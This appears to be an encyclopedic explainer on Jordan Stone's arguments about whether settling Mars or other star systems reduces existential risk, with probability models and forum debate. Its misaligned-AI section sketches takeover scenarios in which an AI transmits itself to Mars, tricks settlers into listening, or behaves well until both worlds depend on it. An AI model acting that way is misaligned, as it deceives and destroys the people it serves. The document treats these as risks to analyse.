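# Jordan Stone on whether space settlement reduces existential risk

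## Why do people think settling space protects against extinction, and what is Jordan Stone's view?

Space settlement means founding permanent human communities beyond Earth, whether on the Moon, on Mars, in large space stations or, much later, around other stars. One of the oldest reasons supporters give for it is survival. While all humans live on one planet, a single disaster there could kill everybody, but if some lived elsewhere, they could carry on. Jordan Stone, an astrobiologist by training who now works on the governance of space, accepts part of this "insurance argument". In writings from 2023 to 2026, he has argued that settling Mars would protect humanity from very little this century, and that an unplanned spread to other stars would leave it in more danger.

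### The insurance argument

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of the argument in 2001. Thinking of new biological weapons, he doubted that humanity would last another thousand years without spreading into space, because "there are too many accidents that can befall life on a single planet". In 2006 Michael Griffin, then the head of NASA, said that "the history of life on Earth is the history of extinction events" and concluded that expansion into the solar system is ultimately about the survival of the species. Biology gives the argument some support, since species that live over a wide range tend to be harder to wipe out. But the analogy is loose, because widespread animals live in places that already suit them, and no place beyond Earth yet suits humans.

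Elon Musk has built a company around the idea. At a congress in Guadalajara in September 2016, he presented plans for a self-sustaining city on Mars, with settlement to begin in 2022. The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk wants to send a million people to Mars* (2016) described the aim as protecting humanity "from certain doom". Musk published the plan in the journal *New Space* the next year. According to Jenkins (2017), in *How Elon Musk Plans to Create a 'Self-Sustaining City' on Mars*, its premise is that humanity will go extinct unless it colonises another planet. The insurance argument doesn't need so strong a premise, because people can insure against a disaster without believing it is certain to happen.

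Musk has pushed back his dates several times and changed his first destination, but his reason for settling space has stayed the same. In February 2026 he said SpaceX would build a "self-growing city" on the Moon before one on Mars. According to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Prioritizes Lunar 'Self-Growing City' Over Mars Project, Musk Says*, he said the priority was "securing the future of civilization" and the Moon was faster.

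Within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, people have made the case with more attention to particular dangers. Christopher Lankhof's *Security Among The Stars*, an essay written for a Swiss research fellowship in 2022, examines how having some people live off Earth would change humanity's exposure to each of the widely accepted risks. Lankhof concludes that settlement could make extinction less likely at a manageable cost, "but only if we do it right". A commenter on the EA Forum who writes as Arepo adds what may be the best argument for settlement. Most defences work against one danger and depend on something that could fail, such as a safety mechanism for an AI nobody yet understands, or a global institution that somebody could overthrow. A larger population spread over more places is harder to kill whatever the weapon, which is a good reason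 to value settlement when we cannot predict which disaster will come.

A writer on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, judged that refuges in space are "not crazy" but that it was unclear whether they were the best use of money. On that view, Musk's contribution was to make a seemingly hopeless project cheap enough to be worth comparing with others.

Academic philosophers have also debated the argument. Ian Stoner argued in 2017 that humans ought not to colonise Mars because doing so would breach a principle of scientific conservation, roughly a duty not to spoil things that science has reason to study. He held that nothing outweighs this duty in the case of Mars. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, Gottlieb (2019) takes no side on whether the duty exists. He argues that some considerations are strong enough to make breaching it permissible, and that Stoner has therefore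 not shown colonisation to be wrong. Gottlieb leaves open whether anyone has an obligation to colonise Mars and closes by discussing what it would take to show one, including how people ought to weigh benefits in the very distant future. Someone could agree with him that protecting humanity could justify a city on Mars and still doubt, as Stone does, that the city would provide much protection.

### Extinction and existential risk

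The term "existential risk" in Gottlieb's title covers more than extinction. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny, for example, would count as an existential catastrophe even if the population kept growing. The philosopher Toby Ord popularised a definition of this kind in *The Precipice*, and Stone builds on it.

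The distinction matters because backups guard mainly against extinction. In the EA Forum post *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024), Matthew Rendall largely defends the protective value of settlement, but grants that the overall result could still be bad if most settlements became dystopias. He notes in the comments that in a war between worlds, an attacker might want to conquer rather than destroy. Humanity would then survive, possibly with suffering on an astronomical scale. Researchers call this kind of danger an s-risk. A policy can therefore lower the chance of extinction while raising the chance of something that many people would consider as bad or worse.

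### The arithmetic of backups

The core of the insurance argument is simple probability. Suppose each settlement, including Earth, has a chance p of perishing in a given period, say a century, independently of the others. Humanity dies out in that period only if every settlement perishes, and with n settlements the chance of that is pⁿ. If p is 10%, the chance of extinction is 10% with one settlement, 1% with two and 0.1% with three.

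This covers a single period. Over many periods a good deal depends on whether survivors resettle the worlds that others have lost. If they do, each period starts again with n settlements, and the chance of lasting T periods is (1 − pⁿ) raised to the power T. If they never do, the backups run out one by one, and the chance of lasting T periods falls to 1 − (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)ⁿ. With p at 10%, the figures are:

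| Settlements | Chance that all perish in one period | Chance of lasting ten periods, with resettlement | Chance of lasting ten periods, without resettlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 1% | 90% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99% | 72% |

With resettlement, humanity lasts on average 1/pⁿ periods, or 10, 100 and 1,000 periods for one, two and three settlements. The value of p here is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true one, but the pattern holds for any small p. It explains why the argument appeals to people who care about the very long term.

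Rendall wrote his post about this. The philosopher David Thorstad had argued that if the risk of catastrophe stays high century after century, the future is probably short, so there is less to gain by averting any single danger. The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which risk will drop sharply. Thorstad doubts that settling space would cause that drop. Rendall thinks it might, because only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

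The calculation depends on two conditions: the settlements must be self-sustaining, and their risks must be independent.

A self-sustaining settlement could survive and grow without supplies from Earth. Suppose a Martian town cannot make its own medicines or computer chips. If everyone on Earth dies, the town soon dies out too, so the chance of losing everyone is back to 10%, the same as with no town. Kai Williams raised this difficulty under Rendall's post. Living on another planet probably always requires technology at least as advanced as today's, and a settlement might rely on Earth for manufactured goods for some time. Arepo replied that a settlement can be useful without full independence, because it only has to outlast the disaster and send people back once Earth is safe. This would work for temporary disasters, such as a nuclear winter or an airborne pandemic, if the settlers' supplies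 outlast the danger and they still have ships, but it would not help if a disaster ruined Earth permanently.

Independence is the more troublesome condition. A correlated risk is one that, if it strikes one settlement, is likely to strike the others too. Keeping family photographs on two hard drives protects them if one drive breaks. But if both drives are in the same desk, a house fire would destroy both, and keeping a third drive there wouldn't help.

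In a passage that Rendall quotes, Ord describes disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values as risks that are somewhat correlated across planets. He regards misaligned AI and vacuum decay as almost completely correlated. Misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Ord concludes that settling other planets could not eliminate existential risk. Rendall accepts this for vacuum decay but disputes it for AI.

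If each settlement still has a separate 10% risk, but there is also a 1% chance per period, q, of a disaster that kills everyone everywhere, the chance of total loss becomes q + (1 − q)pⁿ. That is 10.9% for one settlement, 2.0% for two and 1.1% for three. The second settlement provides most of the reduction, and settlements after the third add almost nothing, because even a thousand could not bring the risk below 1%. This assumes that q stays the same as settlements multiply. Stone argues against unplanned interstellar expansion because it would increase q, since each new independent civilisation is another place where a shared disaster could begin.

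### Stone's background and writings

Stone came to the subject from space science. He did doctoral research in astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, at Imperial College London. His Forethought profile lists him as a visiting scholar who works on how rapid AI progress affects space governance and the long-term future. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very capable AI.

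In 2026 Stone announced that he and Chase Hamilton were spinning a new space governance organisation out of Forethought, and invited people to join. Hamilton is a space lawyer in Washington and, according to Forethought's profile, a senior visiting scholar at the organisation. The new group plans to work on subjects including data centres in orbit, military activity beyond Earth orbit and the use of AI on space surveillance data. Stone has estimated that the equivalent of about three people work full time on space governance with the long-term future in mind.

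His views on settlement and existential risk appear mainly in five pieces on the EA Forum:

- 23 September 2023, revised 2 October 2025: *Introduction to space and existential risk*, a survey that runs from asteroid tracking to the monitoring of nuclear weapons. The revised version contains his plainest statement on Mars.
- 15 April 2024: a comment on Rendall's post, in which Stone suggests that settling more planets might make the extinction of all life more likely.
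- About June 2025: a short post on Mars and suffering. Stone was responding to a Mars roadmap that Musk had recently presented after a Starship test flight, a talk that Quillette (2025) covered on 4 June. He asks whether a self-sustaining settlement on Mars might be the point after which expansion through the galaxy can no longer be stopped, and whether one of thousands of distant colonies might then create digital minds that suffer.
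- 18 June 2025: Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, his longest treatment of dangers that could destroy a civilisation of any size, which he calls galactic x-risks.
- 19 February 2026: Stone's *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, a sequel about possible remedies.

Some of Stone's statements seem to conflict. In the 2024 comment he wrote that settlement does not reduce existential risk and might increase it. When he posted the interstellar essay on the forum LessWrong a week after it first appeared, he opened that version by calling people "very wrong about space colonisation increasing long-term existential security". Yet the same essay lists dangers that humanity would escape by living on more than one world, including volcanic eruptions, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, chemical warfare and failed attempts to engineer the climate. In the revised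 introduction, published a few months later, he also expects a spacefaring civilisation to be hardier in the long term than an Earthbound one.

Most of the conflict disappears once the number of settlements is taken into account. In the 2026 sequel, Stone follows Ord in arguing that expansion increases security at first but reduces it when it becomes very large. A few well-established worlds protect against local disasters, but billions of independent ones add little more of that protection and create many more chances for somebody to start a disaster that reaches everyone. Stone's 2024 comment is still blunter than this later version, which is easier to defend.

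In a footnote to the interstellar essay, he also advises patience and says humanity should make itself safer on Earth before it exports a fragile society to harsher places. He favours a long reflection before any interstellar mission. This is a proposed period in which humanity would settle its values and plans before taking irreversible steps.

Stone thinks settling Mars would give humanity little protection from existential risk this century. In the long term, he expects a civilisation on several worlds to be more resilient than one on Earth alone, though he would prefer settlement to follow a period of reflection. He expects the risk to rise if humanity spreads between the stars without a plan.

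## Would a settlement on Mars protect humanity from AI and other dangers this century?

In one sentence of his revised survey, Stone gives five reasons not to count on Mars this century: AI could travel between worlds, nuclear war couldn't make Earth less habitable than Mars, islands are probably safer than Mars in a pandemic, astronomers already have the asteroid threat well under control, and cosmic threats would hit Mars too. He barely argues for any of these there, so most of the support and opposition has to come from other writers.

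A Martian settlement lowers the risk of extinction from a given danger by r × (1 − c) × s, where r is the chance that the danger kills everyone on Earth this century, c is the chance that it then kills the settlers too, and s is the chance that surviving settlers can carry on without Earth. If r or s is close to zero, or c is close to one, the settlement barely reduces the risk.

### Nuclear war and pandemics

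Kbog, a pseudonymous EA Forum writer, gives the fullest defence of Stone's point about nuclear war in *An informal review of space exploration* (2020). Kbog points out that after a large nuclear exchange, Earth would still have breathable air, surface water, soil and the right gravity. The main radioactive isotopes in fallout have half-lives from a few days to thirty years, and a nuclear winter would largely fade within years or decades. Mars would remain cold, dry and airless. Kbog concludes that any society able to sustain an advanced civilisation in space could also survive such a war on Earth.

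This is a good argument about where to build a refuge, but it doesn't show that Mars would be useless. Even a place less pleasant than Earth can serve as a backup if people are alive there when Earth has none. Stone allows for this in his June 2025 essay, where he says that firing missiles at every space station, moon and planet would be very difficult. A reader commenting on *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, the Practical Ethics post discussed earlier, thought instead that anyone able to kill people in bunkers and submarines could send a few warheads to Mars for not much more money. Either way, Mars matters only if the war kills everyone on Earth, including people on remote islands far from any target. That seems unlikely, so r is small and Stone's conclusion holds, though for a slightly different reason than he gives.

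The case for Mars is stronger in a pandemic. The Practical Ethics post describes spacecraft as natural quarantines, and most infections would become apparent during a journey of six months or more. An island would have to keep out boats and planes, and a single lapse could let the disease in. But islanders could still breathe, fish and farm if shipments stopped. Stone's claim is therefore plausible if a Martian town still needs cargo from Earth, but doubtful if the town is self-sufficient.

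A second planet could also be where the plague starts. Kbog modelled this by giving each planet the same chance g of producing a deadly plague, and each plague a chance t of reaching another planet before a quarantine stops it. With two planets, the chance of losing both is g² + 2g(1 − g)t. If g is 10%, as Kbog assumed, that comes to 4.6% when t is 20% and 15.4% when t is 80%, against 10% for Earth alone. The second planet raises the risk whenever a plague is more likely than not to spread between planets. A small Martian town would have few laboratories, though, so this concern applies to a large settlement later on. Kbog also found that having more planets would reduce the risk if the same amount of risky activity were divided between them.

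### Asteroids and cosmic threats

The simple argument for a backup planet works best for asteroids, because no single impact could destroy both planets, but the risk from asteroids is already tiny. By Stone's figures, astronomers had found 877 of an estimated 909 near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km by October 2025, or about 96%. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 found and about 50 left, or about 95%. The percentages differ mainly because the estimated totals differ.

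The risk from smaller objects is less "well managed". In February 2026, NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said the agency had located only about 40% of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres (The Washington Times, 2026). The newspaper also reported that there was currently no way to deflect them. These asteroids could destroy a city, but they wouldn't end the species.

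NASA has shown that deflection can work. In 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened the asteroid's orbit by about 33 minutes. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports that the follow-up mission Hera arrived in November and photographed a crater spanning Dimorphos's whole width. An asteroid 1 km across would have nearly 300 times the mass of Dimorphos at the same density, so one success doesn't settle whether people could deflect a really dangerous one.

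Even so, little risk remains for a Mars settlement to protect against. Kbog cites a NASA estimate that impacts with severe global or extinction-level effects happen about once every six million years. That is a 1 in 60,000 chance per century, before accounting for astronomers' searches for objects that might hit Earth.

Stone's last reason covers dangers such as nearby supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and violent solar flares. He reports estimates of the risk from all cosmic threats over the next hundred years that range from 0.00001% to 1%, which mostly shows how little is known. Most of these events would reach both planets, and Stone notes that people living without a thick atmosphere might be more exposed to the largest flares. But a threat can hit Mars without killing everyone there. For example, if a burst of radiation destroyed Earth's ozone layer, settlers in buried, sealed habitats on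 Mars would lose nothing they depended on, and the same would be true of people in similar habitats on Earth.

### When protection would begin

All this is compatible with the list, in Stone's June 2025 essay, of dangers that humanity would escape by living on more than one world, because the list describes a civilisation that already has settlements able to survive without Earth. In the footnote where he advises patience, Stone says he doesn't regard the list as a strong reason to expand quickly, since "almost none of those scenarios make Earth less habitable than Mars". He expects that to change once settlements are established, large and self-sustaining.

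In the formula, s is close to zero now and might be high in a few centuries. Stone hardly discusses s in the five reasons, but its low value may be the best reason to doubt that a Mars settlement will help this century.

Christopher Lankhof is more hopeful in the 2022 essay *Security Among The Stars*, but agrees with Stone about much of the list. Lankhof finds that spreading to other planets would immediately reduce some dangers, such as supervolcanic eruptions, and leave others unaffected, such as rogue AI. Much of the essay is about stopping a disaster in one settlement from bringing down the rest. A settlement that depends on trade is cheaper to run but more likely to fail when its partners do, so its builders must give up some economic viability for security. Lankhof also expects indirect benefits, including better designs for disaster shelters on Earth.

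Lankhof's best reply to Stone's advice is that people will probably settle space anyway, out of curiosity, pride, rivalry and the hope of profit, so anyone worried about extinction should try to shape the settlements early, while their designs can still be changed. This is a reason to help plan settlements, but it gives little reason to speed them up, and Stone could accept it without changing his mind about Mars.

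### Shelters on Earth

Sealed shelters on Earth would be a much cheaper way than a Mars settlement to keep a few thousand people alive through a catastrophe. Nick D and Rob S (2019) compared such shelters with space colonies in *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, which they wrote for a contest on the blog Slate Star Codex that required two people who disagreed to produce a joint essay.

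They started from Elon Musk's estimate that a self-sustaining Martian city of a million people would cost between $100 billion and $10 trillion. Scaled down to 16,000 people, the estimate is $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport alone. They modeled the shelter on a giant office building that cost about $1 billion in today's money and could house 4,000 families, not including food and energy systems. The scaling favors Mars, because Musk thinks a city needs a million people to sustain itself, so a town of 16,000 at a proportional price might not be a backup at all.

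Their main evidence on safety comes from Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse complex in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993. Over 16 months the oxygen in its air fell from 20.9% to 14.5%, because bacteria flourished in the rich soil. The crew had trouble climbing stairs and doing basic arithmetic until staff outside pumped in more oxygen, which nobody could have done in time on Mars.

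At the end of the essay, the advocate of colonies agreed that people should build shelters on Earth first. The advocate of shelters then conceded the whole debate on political grounds. A government can close a shelter as soon as it loses interest, whereas bringing thousands of colonists home would cost billions and take years. That concession looks too generous. A government could abandon a colony simply by not sending the next supply ship, and everyone there would die unless the colony was self-sustaining.

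In the comments under Lankhof's essay, a critic also guessed that very good shelters would be far cheaper than colonies and offer most of the same benefits. Lankhof answered that shelters don't excite people as much. Another commenter argued that a bored resident of a bunker might order food from outside or leave a vent open, and nobody might notice the mistake until it killed everyone, whereas a similar mistake in space would be obvious at once. This is a fair point about engineered diseases, but putting the shelter somewhere very remote could partly address it.

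Nick D and Rob S judged that a network of shelters on Earth could survive anything a colony could, except rogue AI and "grey goo", meaning runaway swarms of tiny self-copying machines. So Mars's advantage over shelters depends heavily on protection from rogue AI, which Stone and Lankhof think Mars would not provide.

### Misaligned AI

The most serious objection to Mars as a backup is Toby Ord's claim, in *The Precipice*, that if misaligned AI destroyed humanity on Earth, it would almost certainly do the same on other planets.

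A misaligned AI on Earth could send machines to Mars, or it could transmit a copy of itself, or instructions for building one, by radio. The signal would take between about three and 22 minutes, so it would arrive long before anyone could send help. The AI might not need to do either, because settlers who rely on computers to keep their air breathable would probably run the same AI systems as people on Earth. A commenter on the Slate Star Codex essay doubted that a colony would give up AI while Earth was developing ever more powerful versions. Another commenter, John Schilling, thought Martian computers would lag by six months to two years, so settlers would see what the first human-level AI did on Earth before they could run it. That delay would help against an AI that turned on people quickly, but not against one that behaved well until both worlds depended on it.

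Rendall disputes Ord's claim in his April 2024 post. He argues that a dangerous AI can spread as information only if somebody receives it. Some groups would leave Earth to escape its civilisation for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others specifically to preserve humanity. Many of them might refuse all contact. Rendall admits that some contact would get through, since even totalitarian states couldn't stop everyone listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might be very good at tricking people into listening. But some settlements could use a superintelligence of their own to keep it out, others might give up modern technology altogether, and only a minority would have to succeed.

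A commenter called titotal replied that an AI set on killing people wouldn't need a receiver, because sending an automated killer probe is much easier than sending a human colony. Rendall thought an attack on hermits improbable, because it would take a strange set of motives, and added that a settlement might see the probe coming. On 16 April titotal answered that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably do the same across the solar system, where people would be living in more fragile conditions and a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in ten years. On motive, titotal asked why an AI would bother to kill the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Indian Ocean. One possible answer is that it wants every available resource for computing power, which would also be a reason to attack a colony on Pluto.

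For Rendall to be right, at least one settlement must cut itself off in time, survive alone and escape the AI's notice or interest. The settlements' chances of escaping must also be fairly independent. If ten settlements each have an independent 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one escapes. But if they all escape or all fail depending on whether the AI can reach isolated settlements, the chance stays at 10% however many there are.

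titotal is right only if the AI has a goal that requires killing or displacing people everywhere, and can achieve it. titotal doubts that every misaligned AI would hunt down small remnants of humanity. But an AI that ignored remnants might also leave some alive on Earth, so this doubt is only limited support for settling Mars. A Mars settlement makes a difference only if the AI makes Earth unlivable for everybody and then leaves Mars alone. That could happen if it covered Earth with factories and had no use for another planet. But an AI that wanted all of Earth's resources would probably want those of Mars eventually, so the settlers might only gain time.

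Rendall's two ways of hiding are also hard to use on Mars. People there can't give up modern technology, because they need it to breathe. Guarding the settlement with a superintelligence would first require building a safe one, which people on Earth would have just failed to do.

Even the small exception Ord allows with "almost" could matter. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth this century, and a fully self-sustaining Mars settlement would survive in one such case out of twenty, the settlement would lower the risk of extinction by 0.5 percentage points. That is 300 times the reduction from perfect protection against asteroids, at the rate Kbog cites. These numbers are only illustrative, but a small disagreement about how correlated the risks on the two planets are could matter more than everything else on Stone's list.

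Timing is a bigger problem for this century. The critic who preferred shelters thought self-sustaining colonies were unlikely within 60 years unless a radical technology, such as superhuman AI, arrived first. Another commenter thought a colony might provide a meaningful backup by 2050 to 2060, though it wouldn't be fully independent. If the critic is right, people will face the danger from AI before they have a Martian settlement that could survive it. Stone wrote in 2026 that AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was among the most tractable ways to improve the far future, and it would protect people on Earth whether or not anyone had reached Mars.

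## Why might settling many star systems raise the risk of extinction?

Stone thinks a settlement on Mars would do little good this century, but he thinks settling many star systems would do harm. He first set out this second argument in his April 2024 comment under Rendall's post. It runs roughly as follows:

1. At the limits of technology, destruction beats defence, so some disasters would kill even settlements that kept entirely to themselves.
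2. A single settlement could start such a disaster, by accident or on purpose.
3. Settlements around different stars would be light years apart. Messages between them could take thousands of years, so a central government would struggle to notice what any of them was building.
4. The more settlements there are, the likelier it is that one of them starts a disaster that reaches all the others.

His examples were vacuum decay, misaligned superintelligence, self-replicating robots and lasers fired across space. The argument holds if even one of these threats is real. Rendall replied that most scholars who compare attack and defence in wars on Earth think defenders tend to have the advantage. That weakens the examples of robots and lasers, but not vacuum decay, which no army could stop.

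Stone saw three options. Humanity could colonise the galaxy and eventually die out, stay in the solar system until it knew how to govern a galaxy, or send AI systems to watch every colony, which he feared might turn into tyranny. He wrote that if he was right, longtermism was "pretty much bust". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now.

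### How far each danger reaches

In Stone's June 2025 essay, he sorts dangers into three classes by the size of civilisation they could destroy.

Some can ruin only one planet, such as a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact.

Other risks threaten a small spacefaring civilisation. A supernova could harm several neighbouring star systems, and a rogue planet passing through a system could knock the planets there out of their orbits. Such events have a limited range, so Stone expects them to threaten humanity's survival only during a fairly brief phase of its expansion.

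The last class is the galactic x-risks, which can reach a civilisation of any size. Vacuum decay is one. Another is a hostile self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. Stone takes this example from the writer Charlie Stross, who imagined somebody programming such a probe to attack every planet with signs of technology. A third is strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might turn ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact, though Stone thinks a very advanced civilisation could probably contain it.

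Galactic x-risks differ from other risks because they sustain themselves. A supernova's radiation weakens with distance, whereas a self-replicating probe can make as many copies in the thousandth system as in the first. The boundary between galactic and smaller risks is loose, because almost anything that can destroy one star system becomes a galactic danger if somebody uses it millions of times. Stone also counts probes that kill most, but not all, civilisations and stop new ones from emerging, since they would still destroy most of the future's potential.

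### The cumulative chance

Let q be the chance that one star system starts a galactic disaster in a given century. If N systems each run that risk independently for T centuries, the chance that none of them starts one is (1 − q) raised to the power N × T. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^(N×T)

Suppose q is one in a billion and there are a million systems. The risk is then 0.1% in any one century, about 63% over 1,000 centuries, and over 99.99% over 10,000 centuries. With a single system and the same q, the risk over 10,000 centuries would be 1 in 100,000. Ten thousand centuries is a million years, which is a short time in the life of most stars.

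Stone argues that motives hardly matter when there are this many chances for someone to destroy the galaxy. He guesses that the most likely motive would be to end astronomical suffering in it.

The formula assumes that q never falls. Toby Ord, commenting under the essay, said that a civilisation can hope to survive indefinitely only if it keeps cutting its risk by some constant fraction each century. In the example, if q fell by 1% every century while the number of systems stayed at a million, the risk over all future time would be only about 10%. But Ord pointed out that humanity might add billions of places within a few centuries, and q would have to fall fast enough to offset that growth.

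### Toby Ord's model

Ord had long held that extra settlements don't help against correlated risks. He wrote that he hadn't previously noticed they could multiply the risk of accidents, even if all the settlements were coordinated and well-intentioned. He offered a small model to show how this added risk could outweigh the benefit of backups.

Each planet has a chance p per century of destroying its own civilisation and a separate chance q of destroying everybody's. Survivors resettle lost planets unless all are lost in the same century. With n planets, the risk to humanity per century is about:

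pⁿ + n × q

The insurance argument is based on the first term, and the second term represents the new danger. Ord set p at 10% and q at one in a million.

| Planets | Risk of losing all to separate disasters | Risk that one planet destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in a million | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2 in a million | 1% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | about 7 in a million |
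| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

The last row uses the exact formula, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, because n × q is accurate only while it is small.

Each new planet cuts the first term to a tenth of what it was and adds one in a million to the second. Total risk therefore falls at first, then rises once the cuts become smaller than the addition. The sixth planet cuts the first term by nine in a million, so total risk still falls. The seventh cuts it by only 0.9 in a million, so total risk rises slightly. At around 10,000 planets humanity is back to the risk it had with two, and at around 105,000 it is no safer than it was on Earth alone.

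Ord called the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary, but the safest number of planets stays small when those numbers change. If q were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the safest number would rise only from six to nine. The danger of going far beyond that number, however, depends almost entirely on q. With the lower value, a million planets would face a risk of 0.1% per century, a hundred times less than the 10% Ord assumed for one planet. In the model, large-scale settlement could therefore be worse than staying on Earth, but nobody knows q well enough to say whether it would be.

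Ord doubted that doubling a star system's population would double its chance of destroying everyone, because a well-governed system can restrain its most reckless citizens. But nobody may be able to restrain a reckless system, so the total risk depends on the number of independent governments rather than the number of people. With 100 billion governments, keeping the total risk near 1% per century would require each to keep its own chance of destroying everyone below about one in ten trillion per century.

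### Are the chances really independent?

A commenter, MichaelStJules, suspected that Stone was treating the chances of disaster as more independent than they are. If tails means disaster, repeatedly flipping a fair coin will eventually bring disaster, but flipping a coin with two heads never will, and a long run of heads suggests the coin has two heads. Similarly, galactic disasters may be impossible in our universe.

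If c is the chance that such a disaster is possible at all, the overall risk is c × (1 − (1 − q)^(N×T)), which can never exceed c, however many settlements there are. Survival is also evidence that such a disaster is impossible. With a million systems and q at one in a billion, 1,000 centuries without one would lower c from 50% to about 27%, and 10,000 would lower it to less than 0.01%.

Stone accepted the point but answered that a galactic civilisation needs the coin that always lands heads, and would have to tell it from one that lands heads 99.9999999% of the time. He wasn't sure how anyone could. This leaves the cap in place, but it is a good reply to anyone who hopes to learn whether the risk is zero before expanding. On one planet, a risk of zero and a risk of one in a billion per century would almost certainly look the same for millions of years. Telling them apart by experience would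 require settling a great many systems and seeing what happens.

Another commenter, Joseph_Chu, thought humanity's survival might be some evidence against this risk, because the universe is 13.8 billion years old and older civilisations have had plenty of time to start a galactic disaster. Stone replied that if there had been any, one of their disasters would have killed us, so our survival may mean only that no older civilisations emerged.

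Physicists' opinions suggest a rough cap on the risk from artificial vacuum decay. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 20 experts, who on average gave a 45.6% chance that the vacuum is metastable, meaning that it could fall to a lower-energy state. If it is, they gave an average chance of 18.8% that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the fall. Multiplying the averages gives about a 9% chance that technology could trigger vacuum decay.

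The answers behind the second average were sharply split. Eleven of the 20 respondents answered 0%, some of them because the hot early universe should already have triggered any decay that could be triggered. Five answered 90% or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone found the second group persuasive, but Lukas Finnveden disagreed in a comment under Stone's essay. He pointed out that physics can describe a black hole far heavier than everything in the observable universe, but nobody could ever gather the material to make one. *Destroying the universe*, an online essay that works through several possible triggers, puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could do it at about 25%, which is higher than the survey's figure.

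The upper limit on the risk from all the dangers together is higher than the limit for vacuum decay alone. Stone told a commenter that each item on his list could probably be disregarded by itself, but that the whole list convinced him that at least one or two were possible. He also assumes he has thought of fewer than half of the dangers that exist. Even so, in his 2026 sequel he puts the chance that galactic x-risks are real and able to destroy a galactic civilisation at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day", so by his own estimate the total risk from them can't be higher than that.

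A commenter called OscarD suggested that people could also break the independence assumption deliberately, by making star systems alike, but that this might be bad for liberalism and for the variety of ways in which people could flourish. Stone takes up the idea in a footnote to the sequel, saying that if every system ran the same program, the chance of a galactic disaster would be very close to either 0 or 1.

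That is true of disasters that somebody chooses to cause, but less true of accidents. If a million identical governments each approve the same experiment, and each experiment has a small chance of going wrong, their agreement doesn't reduce the number of chances. Uniformity helps against accidents only if the governments all agree not to run the experiment.

### What "probably doom" means

Stone says in the title of his essay that interstellar travel will "probably doom the long-term future". When the EA Forum polled readers on that claim, he wrote that by "probably" he apparently meant "just over 50% chance".

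Dan_Keys, another commenter, said the claim could mean either that more than half of all advanced civilisations that grow very large wipe themselves out, or that probably almost all of them do. Keys agreed with the first reading and said it didn't change the overall story much. He rejected the second, which would make humanity's future worth much less than it seems and might mean that civilisations do better to stay small.

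Stone's argument fits the second reading better. If galactic disasters are possible and settlements are independent, the formula makes extinction almost certain eventually, so most of the doubt is about whether such disasters are possible. Someone only just over 50% confident that they are would give humanity about the same odds on either reading, but the readings differ in what people could do about the risk. On the second, a discovery in physics could settle most of the question before anybody left the solar system.

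David Mathers commented that the argument, if correct, was "very bad news for longtermism", because preventing extinction now would save a much less valuable future. A 50% chance of doom would still leave about half the value, and possibly more, because a civilisation that eventually destroys itself may have flourished for a very long time first.

In Ord's model, that run can be measured by multiplying the number of planets by the average number of centuries they would last. Seven planets would last about 140,000 centuries on average, while a million planets would last only a century or two. Both come to about a million planet-centuries, and so does any number of planets in between. A huge civilisation in this model therefore contains about as much life in total as a small one, but over a shorter time. Ord also wrote that, in the worst case, settling other star systems might add no expected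 value. For Mathers's purposes, a million planet-centuries is far more than humanity has had so far, but far less than many longtermists hope for.

### Mars as a point of no return

If the danger comes from an expansion that nobody can stop, it matters when the expansion becomes unstoppable. In his short post on Mars, Stone guessed that this would happen when a self-sustaining settlement was founded there. He attributed a similar view, from memory, to the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who he said thought such a colony would drift away from Earth culturally and people on Earth would no longer control what it did.

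Stone used this to argue that a Mars settlement could be a huge s-risk. He thought at least one of thousands of independent colonies would almost certainly create trillions of suffering digital minds, if digital minds can feel anything. Preventing this would require a galaxy-wide system of government, and nobody knows whether one is possible. If Mars is the point of no return, people would need to answer that question before settling there.

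"Nearly certain" is too strong for thousands of colonies. As one commenter objected, the total risk depends on the risk from each colony. If that is one in a million, a thousand colonies give a total risk of 0.1%, while a hundred million make extinction practically certain. Stone conceded this, though he said he would start to get very worried at about a thousand colonies.

The s-risk argument doesn't depend on a weapon that can cross the galaxy, because a colony can do terrible things without affecting its neighbours. For the same reason, one such colony wouldn't ruin the rest. Another commenter imagined a galaxy with ten thousand hellish star systems, ten million heavenly ones and ten billion that were ordinary but good, and thought it would still be excellent overall. But Stone later wrote that humanity should not tolerate a mostly great future in which some star systems collapse or suffer,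 even if the expected value is positive.

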